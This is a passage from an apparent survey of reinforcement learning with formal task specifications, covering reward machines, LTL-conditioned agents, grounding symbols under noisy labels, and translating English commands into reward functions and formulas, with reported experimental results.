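Camacho and colleagues nevertheless found that shaping sped up learning in the office grid and the Minecraft-like grid, with 30 runs in each. It didn't help in a third environment, where the agent moved continuously and learned with a deep network, which they couldn't explain. In *RECREG* (2026), automaton-based shaping slightly destabilised learning in a gridworld, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. That result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the best policy, not the one an agent reaches in limited time. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to rewards derived from a potential, not to reward machines in general. The cart's hand-picked rewards of 1, 2 and 10 aren't derived from a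 potential.

### Learning from other stages and other goals

An agent that enters the office without coffee earns nothing, but the same step would have earned a reward of 1 if it had been carrying coffee. A program that has the reward machine can calculate this. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), an earlier method by Toro Icarte and others, keeps separate value estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. The agent can therefore learn how to deliver coffee before it has found any. In the experiments by Camacho and colleagues, QRM learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

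In the bridge task, every visit to the factory now provides data about the last stage. If random movement has an independent one-in-ten chance per episode of reaching each of the wood, the iron and the factory, the agent takes about 18 episodes on average to visit all three, compared with 1,000 for a first complete success. It still has to learn the routes between them. Reuse can't provide data about places the agent has never been, such as a factory behind a door that opens only once the agent has the iron.

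Hindsight experience replay also reuses failures, by treating the place where a failed run ended as if it had been the goal. This turns the run into an example of success. It works only if the program can change the goal, and a bare symbol such as "parked" contains no values to change. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, write the goal into the formula as an inequality, for instance that the car must be within 0.03 of the point (a, b). The program can then replace a and b with the car's actual position.

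The combined method copies each run once for every automaton state and applies hindsight to each copy. It was tested on a simulated car, with four tasks and 20 training runs per method. In the easier tasks, the car had to pass one or two checkpoints and then reach a position. In the harder ones, it also had to end up in a parking space at the correct angle.

Without reuse across automaton states or hindsight, the agent failed completely on the parking tasks. Reuse alone did about as well as the best method when the car only had to reach positions, but it helped little when the final goal was hard to hit. Hindsight alone gave mixed results. Only the combination learned the hardest task, in which the car had to reach two checkpoints in either order and then park precisely. But on a simulated two-jointed arm, no method was clearly best. The car results suggest that long sequences and small targets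 slow learning for different reasons and need different remedies.

### Splitting a task into sub-tasks

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, restrict the language so that a compiler can always find the stages. A designer can ask the agent to achieve a condition, keep another condition true throughout, do one task after another, or do either of two tasks. In their example, a robot must reach point q and then point p without hitting an obstacle or running out of fuel.

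The compiler, SpectRL, turns this into a task monitor, an automaton that also stores numbers. For the robot, these numbers are how well it reached q, how well it reached p, its smallest clearance from the obstacle and its lowest fuel level. A completed run earns the smallest of the four, much like a robustness degree. But the policy also receives the monitor's state, so it can choose actions based on which sub-tasks remain. An incomplete run earns partial credit for finished sub-tasks and for progress on the current one.

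Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this credit preserves the best policy when every action has only one possible result. When an action can have several results, the agent maximises an average that mixes full successes with partial credit, and the proof no longer applies. The tool still learned every task in their benchmark with a success rate of at least 97%.

A 2021 successor, DiRL, splits the learning as well as the reward. It turns the specification into a graph of regions, where each edge is the short task of getting from one region to the next without leaving the safe states. The agent learns a separate policy for each edge, so it no longer has to succeed by chance at every stage in the same episode. However, success rates multiply along the path, so five edges with a 90% success rate each give only 59% overall.

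A single edge can still be too hard, for example if the next region lies beyond a maze of obstacles. In *Overcoming Exploration*, Cai, Aasi and colleagues (2023) first run a path planner on a map of the obstacles. The agent then earns a reward each time it gets further along the planned path than it has so far in that episode. The furthest point reached becomes part of its state, so going back and forth earns nothing extra. This worked better than rewarding the agent only on arrival or by its distance to the goal, but it requires a map.

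Separate policies also create a new problem when the first edge ends at a large region. The first policy gets full credit for arriving anywhere in that region, even at a spot from which the agent can't continue. The mistake shows up only at the next edge, whose policy can't undo it.

### Rewriting a specification that is too coarse

In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) present AutoSpec, a program that corrects such specifications automatically. It looks for edges with low success rates, examines sample runs and tries four kinds of change. They tested each kind of change in a simulated set of rooms built with the fault it was meant to fix.

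| Fault | Change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target region includes a room with no way out | Keep only the part that successful runs reached | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest route leads through a dangerous passage | Exclude the states just before failures | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | Add a waypoint halfway along successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is out of reach from some starting points | Keep only the starting points that led to success | 40% | 80% |

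The fourth kind of change (counting the first two rows as one kind) adds a detour through another region. This made success possible where the direct path had always failed. Like the office door, the waypoint gives the agent feedback halfway.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. The converse doesn't hold, so a refinement can rule out good behaviour along with bad. Part of the gain in the last row may come from no longer counting the hopeless starting points.

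In a larger test with 100 rooms and randomly generated layouts, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to about 60% over five runs. Average computing time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. The success rates were calculated by multiplying the rates for individual edges rather than by counting complete runs that succeeded, so they can be wrong if one policy tends to leave the agent in an unusually good or bad place for the next.

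AutoSpec can make rare successes common, but only if the underlying learner first finds some successful runs. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with LSTS, a learner that spreads its training over all edges at once, three edges had no successes, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to use on them.

### Formulas the agent has not seen before

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains one agent to follow any LTL formula over a fixed set of propositions, without retraining for each one. It converts the formula to a Büchi automaton and lists the paths that lead to acceptance. Each path becomes a sequence of instructions on what to reach next and what to avoid on the way. During training, the agent receives random sequences, starting with easy ones. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should avoid. Given a new formula, the agent estimates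 its chances on each possible sequence and follows the most promising one.

The agent trained for 15 million steps in each environment. In the first, a 7 × 7 grid of letters, it trained on sequences of at most three instructions and then satisfied five new formulas in 97% to 100% of runs. In a second, where a simulated robot drives between coloured zones, it satisfied six new formulas in 90% to 98% of runs.

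Estimating the value of the whole sequence helps the agent avoid bad early choices. In one test, the robot had to reach a green or yellow zone without touching blue, and also reach a magenta zone at some point. Jackermeier and Abate arranged the zones so that the blue ones made green a poor choice. Their agent succeeded in 79.6% of runs. An earlier method, GCRL-LTL, which ignores the ban on blue when it chooses its target, succeeded in 9.2%.

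An agent that looks ahead, however, can face long sequences unlike anything in its training data. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) give the agent only the current instruction and treat the things to avoid as a hard constraint. On four longer formulas in the letter grid, their method, GenZ-LTL, succeeded in 95% of runs on average, compared with 76% for DeepLTL. With coloured zones, the rates were 98% and 87%.

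Part of this gap may come from the test. On four of Jackermeier and Abate's own grid formulas, DeepLTL's success rate averaged only 87% in the new comparison, although it almost never violated the formulas and most failed runs ran out of time. Guo and colleagues removed the randomness from each policy's actions, which can leave an agent repeating the same moves. They also acknowledge that solving one instruction at a time can lead the agent into a dead end even when the formula is satisfiable. The agent switches to another instruction if one takes too long, but switching doesn't undo what it has already done.

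### Which formulas are hard

The largest comparison so far is *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 19 environment variants. It also includes LTL2Action, which feeds the whole formula to a neural network, and RAD-embeddings, which feeds in the whole automaton instead. The table gives success rates first on formulas like those in training, then on unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
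|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

The unfamiliar formulas were also longer, and successful runs on them typically took about twice as many steps, so the drop reflects both unfamiliarity and length. Another caveat is that the team behind GenZ-LTL built the benchmark. In a separate test on the letter grid, several methods succeeded less often as sequences grew from two to ten steps.

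What a specification forbids can matter more than its length. Jackermeier and Abate compared sequences of twelve letters to visit with sequences of six, each with another letter to avoid on the way. On the shorter sequences, GCRL-LTL's success rate fell from 93% to 62% and LTL2Action's from 89% to 13%. DeepLTL's fell only from 98% to 95%, but it was 82% on a short formula that bans five letters at once, which rules out 10 of the 49 squares. In the benchmark, adding regions to avoid lowered even GenZ-LTL's success rate.

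The size of the automaton is a poor predictor of difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded in 98% of runs on a formula whose automaton has 656 states. That formula contains an "or", and one way to satisfy it is to visit three letters in order while avoiding three others on each of the last two legs. Extra ways to satisfy a formula make the task easier in principle, but the agent has to recognise them. In the benchmark, they often shortened the successful runs, but DeepLTL and LTL2Action succeeded less often, probably because they had not trained on such formulas.

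A larger vocabulary also makes learning harder. When Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of regions in a simple two-dimensional world from 8 to 20, success rates generally fell. In some training runs, the agent never learned to reach one particular region, so it failed every task that included that region.

Several studies found that a specification is easier to learn if it has few stages, few things to avoid, and no early choice that can block a later stage. There is less evidence that small targets slow learning, and it comes mainly from the parking tasks. All these comparisons took place in simulation, mostly in grids, sets of rooms or fields of coloured zones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their environments are abstract, and even their robot arm only moves to regions and never grasps anything. The simulators also supplied correct labels at every step. Shaping, reuse and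 decomposition all depend on these labels being correct, because one wrong label can put the automaton in the wrong state for the rest of the run.

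## Connecting the symbols of a specification to what the agent observes

Computing a reward from the formula ¬b U g requires a labelling function that determines, at every step, whether b and g are true. A robot observes pixel values from its cameras and angles from its joints, and neither includes a variable for "touching the table".

In a simulation, a program can read the labels from the simulator's variables, which store the exact position and colour of every object. Most of the experiments described so far did this. Someone still has to decide how close counts as "near", but after that the labels are correct.

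Designers can also write a detector by hand, using measurements that the agent has. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) do this in *RLang*, a language for giving agents background knowledge. In a grid modelled on Minecraft, they define "at a workbench" as the agent's position being either (1, 0) or (1, 3). This definition takes one line of code and is exact, but it becomes wrong if someone moves a workbench. The conditions in Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines are detectors of the same kind, placed inside the machine.

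Nobody can write such a line for camera images, so RLang also lets a designer import a trained classifier as a proposition. But learned detectors make mistakes, and they need a training signal, which in *Programmable Agents* was the reward.

### A program and its verifier

Denil and colleagues simulated a robot arm in the middle of a table, with four blocks at random positions. The task in each episode is a short program such as

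NEAR(HAND, AND(RED, CUBE)).

The program is declarative, so it describes the desired state of the world but not the movements needed to reach it. A second program, the verifier, reads the true state of the simulation, finds the red cube and measures its distance from the hand. At each step, the agent receives a reward of 1 if this distance is below a threshold and −1 otherwise. The agent also receives the task program, but it must learn from the rewards alone which objects "red" and "cube" refer to and how close "near" is.

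The agent's observations form a table with one column for each block and one for the hand. A small detector for each word turns every column into a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form the matrix Φ, which has a row for each property and a column for each object, and each entry measures how strongly the object matches the property. An object's colour values add up to 1, and so do its shape values.

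The task program then combines the rows of Φ. Ordinary logic needs values of exactly 0 or 1, so Denil and colleagues use a soft version:

- not x = 1 − x
- x and y = xy
- x or y = x + y − xy

When the values are 0s and 1s, these rules give the usual results. The example below applies them to the imperfect values of a half-trained agent.

| | Red cube | Red sphere | Blue cube | Blue sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
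| Red | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Cube | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Red and cube | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Cube and not red | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.16 |

The product depends on both values unless one of them is 0, so training can correct both detectors at once, whereas a minimum would depend only on the lower value. However, the product can give equivalent programs different numbers. If "red" has the value 0.9, "red and red" has the value 0.81.

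The combined row, together with a 1 for the hand, gives each object j a relevance pⱼ. The network uses it to decide how much each object affects the others. Object j contributes to the updated description of object i with weight

αᵢⱼ = pⱼ exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₖ pₖ exp(aᵢₖ),

where aᵢⱼ is a learned score. If all the scores are equal and the task is to reach the red cube, the weights in the example are 0.52 for the hand, 0.37 for the red cube and 0.11 for the other three blocks together. An object with a relevance of 0 has no influence at all. The network weights the objects by relevance once more before it chooses a movement.

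All of these steps are differentiable, so the training signal passes back through the attention and the logic to the detectors. If the detector for "red" responds to blue blocks, the hand goes to the wrong block, the reward stays at −1, and training adjusts the detector.

### Reaching for combinations not seen in training

The smaller set of tasks had two colours and two shapes, giving four possible targets. Denil and colleagues trained some agents on all four and others on three, keeping the fourth for testing. The larger set had three colours and three shapes. Agents trained on six of the nine combinations and were tested on the other three, so they had seen every colour and shape, but not in the tested combinations.

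Denil and colleagues compared their programmable agents with a standard network that had no separate detectors or built-in logic. When trained on all four targets, the standard network earned about 0.6 per step, which they consider effectively perfect. With rewards of 1 and −1, the hand was near the target about 80% of the time. When trained on three targets, the network learned those three and failed completely on the fourth. On the larger set, it did no better than an untrained agent, even when trained on all nine targets. The programmable agents that learned their training tasks also reached the held-out targets.

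The team gave one agent from the larger set 100 test episodes under each of several new conditions. It could reach for a block when the program named only a colour or only a shape, or named a property to avoid, such as "the cube that is not red". It also handled a different number of blocks and unfamiliar blocks. To ask for a colour that had never appeared, the team wrote a program meaning "not red, blue or green, or else one of the two colour words that training never used". The agent did much better than chance on such programs. In another test, agents trained on the six combinations and then only on the other three, for 2.5 million steps each time, without getting worse at the first six.

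Training was unstable, however. Denil and colleagues report that it succeeded "in many cases" but don't give a success rate. The good results on new tasks come from the agents whose training worked. Training became much more stable when the critic, the network that estimates future reward, received the true colours and shapes. The comparison on the larger set is also less informative than it looks, because we can't tell whether a network that never learned its training tasks would have generalised.

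Grounding was also easier here than the term suggests, because the agent received each block's colour and shape as separate codes, with a 1 in the position for its colour and another in the position for its shape. The detector for "red" only had to find the right position among nine, which a logistic regression could do. Denil and colleagues left recognising red in an image to future work.

### The grounding inside the reward

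The agent started without any connection between the word "red" and its observations, but the verifier had the correct one from the beginning, so somebody had to solve the grounding problem before training could begin. The experiment shows that an agent can recover a grounding from rewards that were computed with it. This is useful because the trained agent can then carry out new programs with its own detectors, without the verifier.

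*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) repeats this arrangement with images and temporal formulas. The agent moves through a grid, where it may have to reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order without stepping on lava. A network called the symbol grounder estimates from each image which symbol is true. The formula's automaton uses these estimates to predict a reward, and the system corrects the grounder when the prediction differs from the reward received.

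An agent can't learn every symbol this way from a single formula. The grid also contains an apple, but the rewards for this task are the same wherever the apple is, so the agent can't learn from them what "apple" looks like. Pannacci and colleagues trained agents on many formulas at once, and these did almost as well as agents with the true labels, including on new formulas. Their reward, calculated with the true labelling function, is 1 when the formula is satisfied, −1 when it is violated and 0 otherwise.

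Such a reward is easy to compute in a simulation. Outside a simulation, it would require a program that detects when the robot has reached the egg, the pickaxe and the door, and the robot lacks such a detector. A person could judge each run instead, but agents often need millions of training steps. The remaining option is to calculate the reward from imperfect labels.

### What one false report does

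If the verifier for the reaching task gives the wrong sign in a random 1% of steps, the expected reward at each step is 0.98 times the correct one, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The errors do little damage because the verifier checks each step separately.

When a detection error changes a reward machine's state, the effect lasts beyond that step. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "goal reached" in 1% of steps, and the agent never reaches the goal in a 100-step episode. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single false report moves the machine to its accepting state, and the agent receives the full reward.

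This can change which policy is best. Suppose the only route to the goal takes ten steps and succeeds half the time, ending in a bad state otherwise. An agent that takes this route succeeds with probability 0.5, and false reports on the way raise its expected reward to about 0.54. An agent that stands still for 100 steps never succeeds but earns 0.63 on average from false reports alone.

False reports of the bad state instead make longer routes less likely to earn the reward. If the detector wrongly reports a collision in 1% of steps, every extra step carries a 1% chance of losing the reward, as it does under GLTL with an expiry probability of 0.01. The agent therefore again prefers a ten-step route with a real 10% risk of collision to a safe 50-step route.

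Even a very accurate sensor produces many false reports if the event is rare. In an example from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, an office grid has 108 cells, two of them with coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. For an agent equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that there really is coffee when the sensor reports it is

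(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

About one report in three is false. The calculation also depends on the agent's behaviour, since an agent that has learned to walk straight to the coffee machine is there far more often than one that moves at random.

### Keeping track of uncertain progress

An agent can keep a probability for every state of the reward machine and update these probabilities at each step, instead of trusting each label. The obvious way to update them treats labelling errors as independent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* that this can make the probabilities badly wrong.

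In one example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It digs in a cell that it thinks has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. If it digs there again, an update that treats each dig as independent raises the probability that it has found gold to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and after ten digs to 0.97. The correct probability is still 0.3, because every dig is in the same cell, which either contains gold or doesn't.

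Li, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the machine state. The first accepts the most likely label at each step, and the second makes the independent update. The third accounts for the links between labels, usually with a network trained to predict the machine state from the whole history.

| Task | Most likely label | Independent update | Whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find gold and deliver it | Digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cell | Digs in several cells |
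| Fetch a package past a traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Finish the chores in a kitchen | Does the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

In the second task, the agent's only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". In the third, each chore has a one-in-three chance of having been done already, and the agent can't check this from outside. After ten steps outside, the independent update gives each chore a 98% probability of having been done.

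All the agents in this comparison trained on correct rewards, so a faulty memory was enough to cause these failures. The network that used the whole history performed nearly as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments. But outside the gold task, it had learned from 2,000 episodes with true labels and true machine states, and it works only for the reward machine it was trained on.

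The reward can also include a penalty for uncertainty. In *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021) penalised the agent slightly whenever progress depended on a label with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9. One task allowed the agent to visit either of two corners of a grid. The detector for the bottom-left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, while the detector for the other corner worked perfectly, and the agent went to the other corner. This was harmless because either corner completed the task, but in general the behaviour that a detector confirms most clearly need not be what the designer wants.

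Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels. With sensors that were 90% reliable, its agents did about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine, though they took longer to train. They did better in one test, where the task was to take coffee to the office and all three relevant sensors were noisy. This shows that a machine that is correct for perfect labels is not always the best one for noisy labels. In the hand-written machine, a false report of coffee and office at the same step completes the task, so the probability of having finished rose during the episode and sometimes ended it too early. With the learned machine, this probability rose more slowly.

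Longer tasks remain difficult. With 80% reliable sensors, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each report is right with probability 0.8, three in a row are all right 51% of the time and five only 33%, so the program that learns the machine gets fewer error-free examples as tasks get longer. Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, so the verifier must still judge the whole task, though no longer every symbol.

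### Learning the symbols from examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) remove the verifier from training. They first train a classifier to predict labels such as "at a red object" or "drawer open", using a fixed set of trajectories in which every state is labelled. For any new task written as a reward machine, the agent runs the machine on the predicted labels to calculate its own rewards, and never sees a true reward.

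The same trajectories help with sparse rewards. For each symbol and its negation, a network learns to estimate how close a state is to making it true. Five symbols need only ten estimates, which the system combines by taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". The result can be wrong. For example, the minimum may indicate that the agent is close to an object that is both red and blue when no such object exists. But the estimates enter the reward only as potentials, so these errors can slow learning without changing which policy is best.

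The team tested the method in a grid of coloured shapes and with a simulated robot arm that handles drawers and boxes. They compared the method with a reward model, a single network that predicts the reward for a whole task. The reward model was trained on the same data, with advance knowledge of the test tasks. The table gives the two methods' true rewards per episode, averaged over five training runs.

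| Task | Labelled data | Learned symbols | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | 0.04 | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit red, blue and green objects in order, avoiding triangles | −0.84 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Lift the red box and hold it | 41.7 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0 |

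The arm also learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no trajectory in the data involved more than one box. Learning symbols separately made this possible, since the data contained examples of every part of the task. The reward model's failure with the arm was more worrying than the table suggests, because the agent earned high rewards according to the model while its true reward stayed near zero.

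The arm learned none of its tasks without shaping. The labels in the data came from a hand-written labelling function, so the experiments show that the agent can manage without correct labels once it has seen enough of them. Li, Klassen and colleagues suggest that people could provide the labels instead, but they did not test how human mistakes would affect the method.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) infers both the labelling function and the reward machine from sequences of states, without labels. But the inferred symbols have no names, so a designer has to work out what they stand for before using them in a new formula.

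Vision-language models, which are large networks trained on images and text, can also supply labels. In 2024, Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the colour of the agent's cell in the traffic-light task. On recorded runs, its answers were nearly as useful for tracking the machine state as those of a network trained on true labels. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) builds a complete system on this idea. A vision-language model labels a stored set of images, and a smaller classifier learns from those labels. The classifier then provides the labels while the agent trains in the environment, because querying the larger model at every step would be too expensive.

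The system keeps a probability for each of the machine's states and uses physical knowledge to catch some of the errors. For example, if a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, a false report of "drawer open" can't complete the task while the drawer is locked. In a grid world, a robot manipulation environment and a 3D world where the agent collects objects, agents succeeded more often than with earlier rewards based on vision-language models. But to weigh the labels correctly, the system needs the rates at which the model misses each symbol or reports it falsely. Parac and colleagues measure these rates by comparing the model's labels with true ones on a sample of trajectories.

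## Translating natural-language commands into reward functions

In most of the work so far, someone who knows the notation writes the formula, program or reward machine. A person who wants a chair moved would rather say so in English, so software has to translate the command into a reward function.

### Rewards as the target language

MacGlashan and colleagues translated commands into reward functions instead of action sequences. Their system turns a command such as "take the chair to the green room" into a condition that has to be true at the end, and a planner works out the actions for the environment at hand. Translated directly into actions, the same command might become three steps south, two steps west and a push in one particular house. That sequence would fail if someone moved the chair or if the robot moved differently. The learned translations worked in new environments.

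The language's vocabulary consists of functions such as blockInRoom, which is true when a given block is inside a given room. When the function becomes true, the agent earns a reward of 1 and the task ends. A designer must define these functions and the possible task types in advance, so the translator can only choose among tasks the designer thought of.

Suppose a translator is trained on examples that pair "take the block to the blue room" with the reward function "block0 is in room1", because room1 is blue. If room1 then swaps colours with another room, the translator's reward function specifies the wrong room. A lifted reward function avoids this by describing the room instead of naming it. The translator outputs "block0 is in the room that is blue", and a separate grounding module finds which room that is. In the system by Arumugam and colleagues, the grounding module is a lookup table,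 which is enough as long as no two rooms have the same colour.

MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014), in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, show how a translator can produce such an output. For "take the yellow chair to the red room", the lifted task is blockInRoom(?o, ?r), and the command adds the constraints that the object ?o is yellow and the room ?r is red. A program writes the task and constraints as a string of words, "blockInRoom block room isYellow block isRed room". IBM Model 2, a statistical model from the early 1990s for translating between French and English, can then treat the string as a sentence in a foreign language. It learns from paired sentences how likely each word in one language is to correspond to each word in the other, and how their positions line up.

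*Translating English to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for learning the meanings of individual words from commands paired with demonstrations, so nobody has to write the strings for the training data. A single demonstration is ambiguous because a robot that pushes a yellow chair into a red room also enters the room itself. But "red" and "chair" recur in other commands, and only some meanings fit all the demonstrations paired with those commands.

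### Commands at three levels of detail

People give commands at very different levels of detail. Arumugam and colleagues cite an expert who, while training a forklift driver, said both "grab a pallet" and "tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. They describe their test world, which has coloured rooms and objects that a robot can push, at three levels. The most detailed level has single steps north, south, east and west. The middle level has only rooms and doors, and the coarsest has only rooms. The translator picks a level and a reward function, and the planner solves the task at that level.

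For the training data, crowd workers watched videos of ten tasks and typed the command they would have given, at a level of detail the researchers specified. This produced 3,047 commands: 1,309 detailed, 872 at the middle level and 866 coarse. The team compared four translators on commands held out from their training.

| Translator | Correct level | Correct reward function |
|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2, which aligns words | 79.9% | 27.3% |
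| Neural network that ignores word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network, separate outputs for each level | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network, one output for all levels | 95.9% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the recurrent network reading the words in order. Swapping the colours in "Take the chair from the red room to the blue room" changes the meaning, but a network that ignores word order can't tell the two sentences apart.

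The team also trained the best network on one level at a time and tested it on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on detailed | Tested on middle | Tested on coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed commands | 77.7% | 28.1% | 23.3% |
| Middle-level commands | 32.8% | 83.0% | 74.7% |
| Coarse commands | 14.2% | 58.6% | 87.9% |

Accuracy drops sharply between detailed commands and the other two levels. The drop from the middle level to the coarse level is much smaller, probably because people mention rooms at both.

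Choosing the right level also saves planning time. In a larger version of the world, the robot could start moving within a second on 90% of the tasks, while a planner that considered only single steps took more than 20 seconds on half of them. In the original, smaller world, though, planning by levels was slower on 23% of the tasks.

The network interpreted 31% of the "north" commands as "south", and 15% of the "east" commands as "west". Arumugam and colleagues traced this to the videos, in which the robot faced south. Most people called that direction south, but some took the robot's point of view and called it north, so the training data contained both meanings. The network also often confused going to a room with moving an object there. It interpreted 16.7% of the detailed commands for going to the green room as commands to move an object. Some people had described moving the chair by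 listing only the steps, such as south, then west, then north, without mentioning the chair, so their commands looked almost the same as directions for walking to the room.

All the videos started from the same arrangement of rooms and objects, and the network chose from a fixed list of reward functions. The 80.5% result therefore measures how well the network handled new wordings of familiar tasks, not new tasks or new houses.

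### Commands that describe a path

The command "Go three steps south, then two steps west" specifies actions rather than a goal. A designer could write a reward function for this exact path, but every other path would need its own. In *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues (2017) built a translator for both goal commands and action commands. It outputs a function and an argument, such as "agentInRoom, red" for a goal or "goUp, 3" for an action. A planner works out how to reach the goals, and the robot carries out the action commands directly.

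Separating the function from the argument helps a translator handle new combinations. A translator trained on "up three" and "down four" should be able to translate "up four". The 2017 recurrent network can't, because it treats each combination as a single output.

| Translator | Path commands | Goal commands | New path combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network by Arumugam and colleagues | 95.8% | 87.2% | 0% |
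| Function and argument from one shared network | 96.6% | 87.9% | 20.2% |
| Function and argument from two separate networks | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.0% |

The separate networks look slightly worse on goal commands, but the test contained only 86 of them, so the three-percentage-point difference is about three commands. A more serious limitation is that experts first had to split long commands into single steps by hand.

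Karamcheti and colleagues end with a command their system can't represent: "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway". The command specifies more than a final state but doesn't fix a path. If b means being in the red hallway and g means being in the blue room, it can be written as ¬b U g, or "not b until g".

### From commands to temporal logic

The Brown University group and others later translated commands into LTL. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces this line of work. Gopalan and colleagues (2018) trained a network on commands paired with formulas, and two later groups replaced the formulas with examples of behaviour that satisfied them. All these systems had to be retrained for each new environment.

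Liu and colleagues' own system, Lang2LTL, avoids the retraining by lifting. Given "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank", it works in three steps:

1. GPT-4, a large language model, picks out the phrases that refer to places: "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system looks for the closest match to each phrase on a map, by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds a Walmart and a branch of Chase.
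3. A smaller language model translates "Go to A, but only after B" into ◇A ∧ (¬A U B), and the system puts the two places back into the formula.

The model in step 3 is given no place names, so it doesn't matter that the city is new. Across 21 cities outside the training data, the system translated 81.8% of commands correctly. The first two steps were each right about 98% of the time. If their errors are independent, the third step was right only about 85% of the time, so most of the errors come from writing the formula. Accuracy was also lower for types of formula missing from the training data. Without further training, accuracy on commands collected by other researchers was 78% for the world of coloured rooms and 49% for outdoor landmarks.

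Lang2LTL also controlled a four-legged robot in two indoor spaces, where it correctly interpreted 52 commands. Twelve of these were impossible to carry out, and the planner detected this and stopped. Liu and colleagues compared Lang2LTL with Code as Policies, in which a language model writes the robot's program directly. Code as Policies behaved acceptably on 23 of the 52 commands and did not explicitly detect the impossible ones. But Liu and colleagues also mention commands that Lang2LTL got wrong, apparently in addition to the 52, so the comparison probably favours Lang2LTL.

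### How well language models translated in 2026

Large language models can now write formulas without any special training. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 897 randomly generated formulas, plus rewritten versions of many of these. Fixed rules turned each formula into stiff English, and three language models paraphrased the result, producing 5,900 sentence-formula pairs in total. A translation counted as correct if a program confirmed it was logically equivalent to the original formula.

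| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger, had more nested temporal operators or needed bigger automata. Sentence length made little difference once these factors were held fixed. Some formulas have up to nine nested temporal operators, which is unlikely in a command to a robot, so accuracy on everyday commands should be higher. On an older benchmark of simpler formulas, the best result was 32 of 42 (76%), although earlier work had reported 95% to 100% on it.

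Some of the apparent errors came from the test itself, probably because the language models that wrote its paraphrases had changed the meaning of some sentences. Bayat and colleagues checked the paraphrases that every model had translated wrongly and rewrote 29% of all paraphrases, which raised the average success rate by about ten points.

The team also measured behaviour, using a model of a two-wheeled vehicle that moves among coloured regions. Most failures came from translation, as Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48% of the commands for this vehicle correctly. The rest of the system computes a controller from a known model of the vehicle, without reinforcement learning. It found a controller for 97% of the correct translations it could process, and every controller satisfied its formula.

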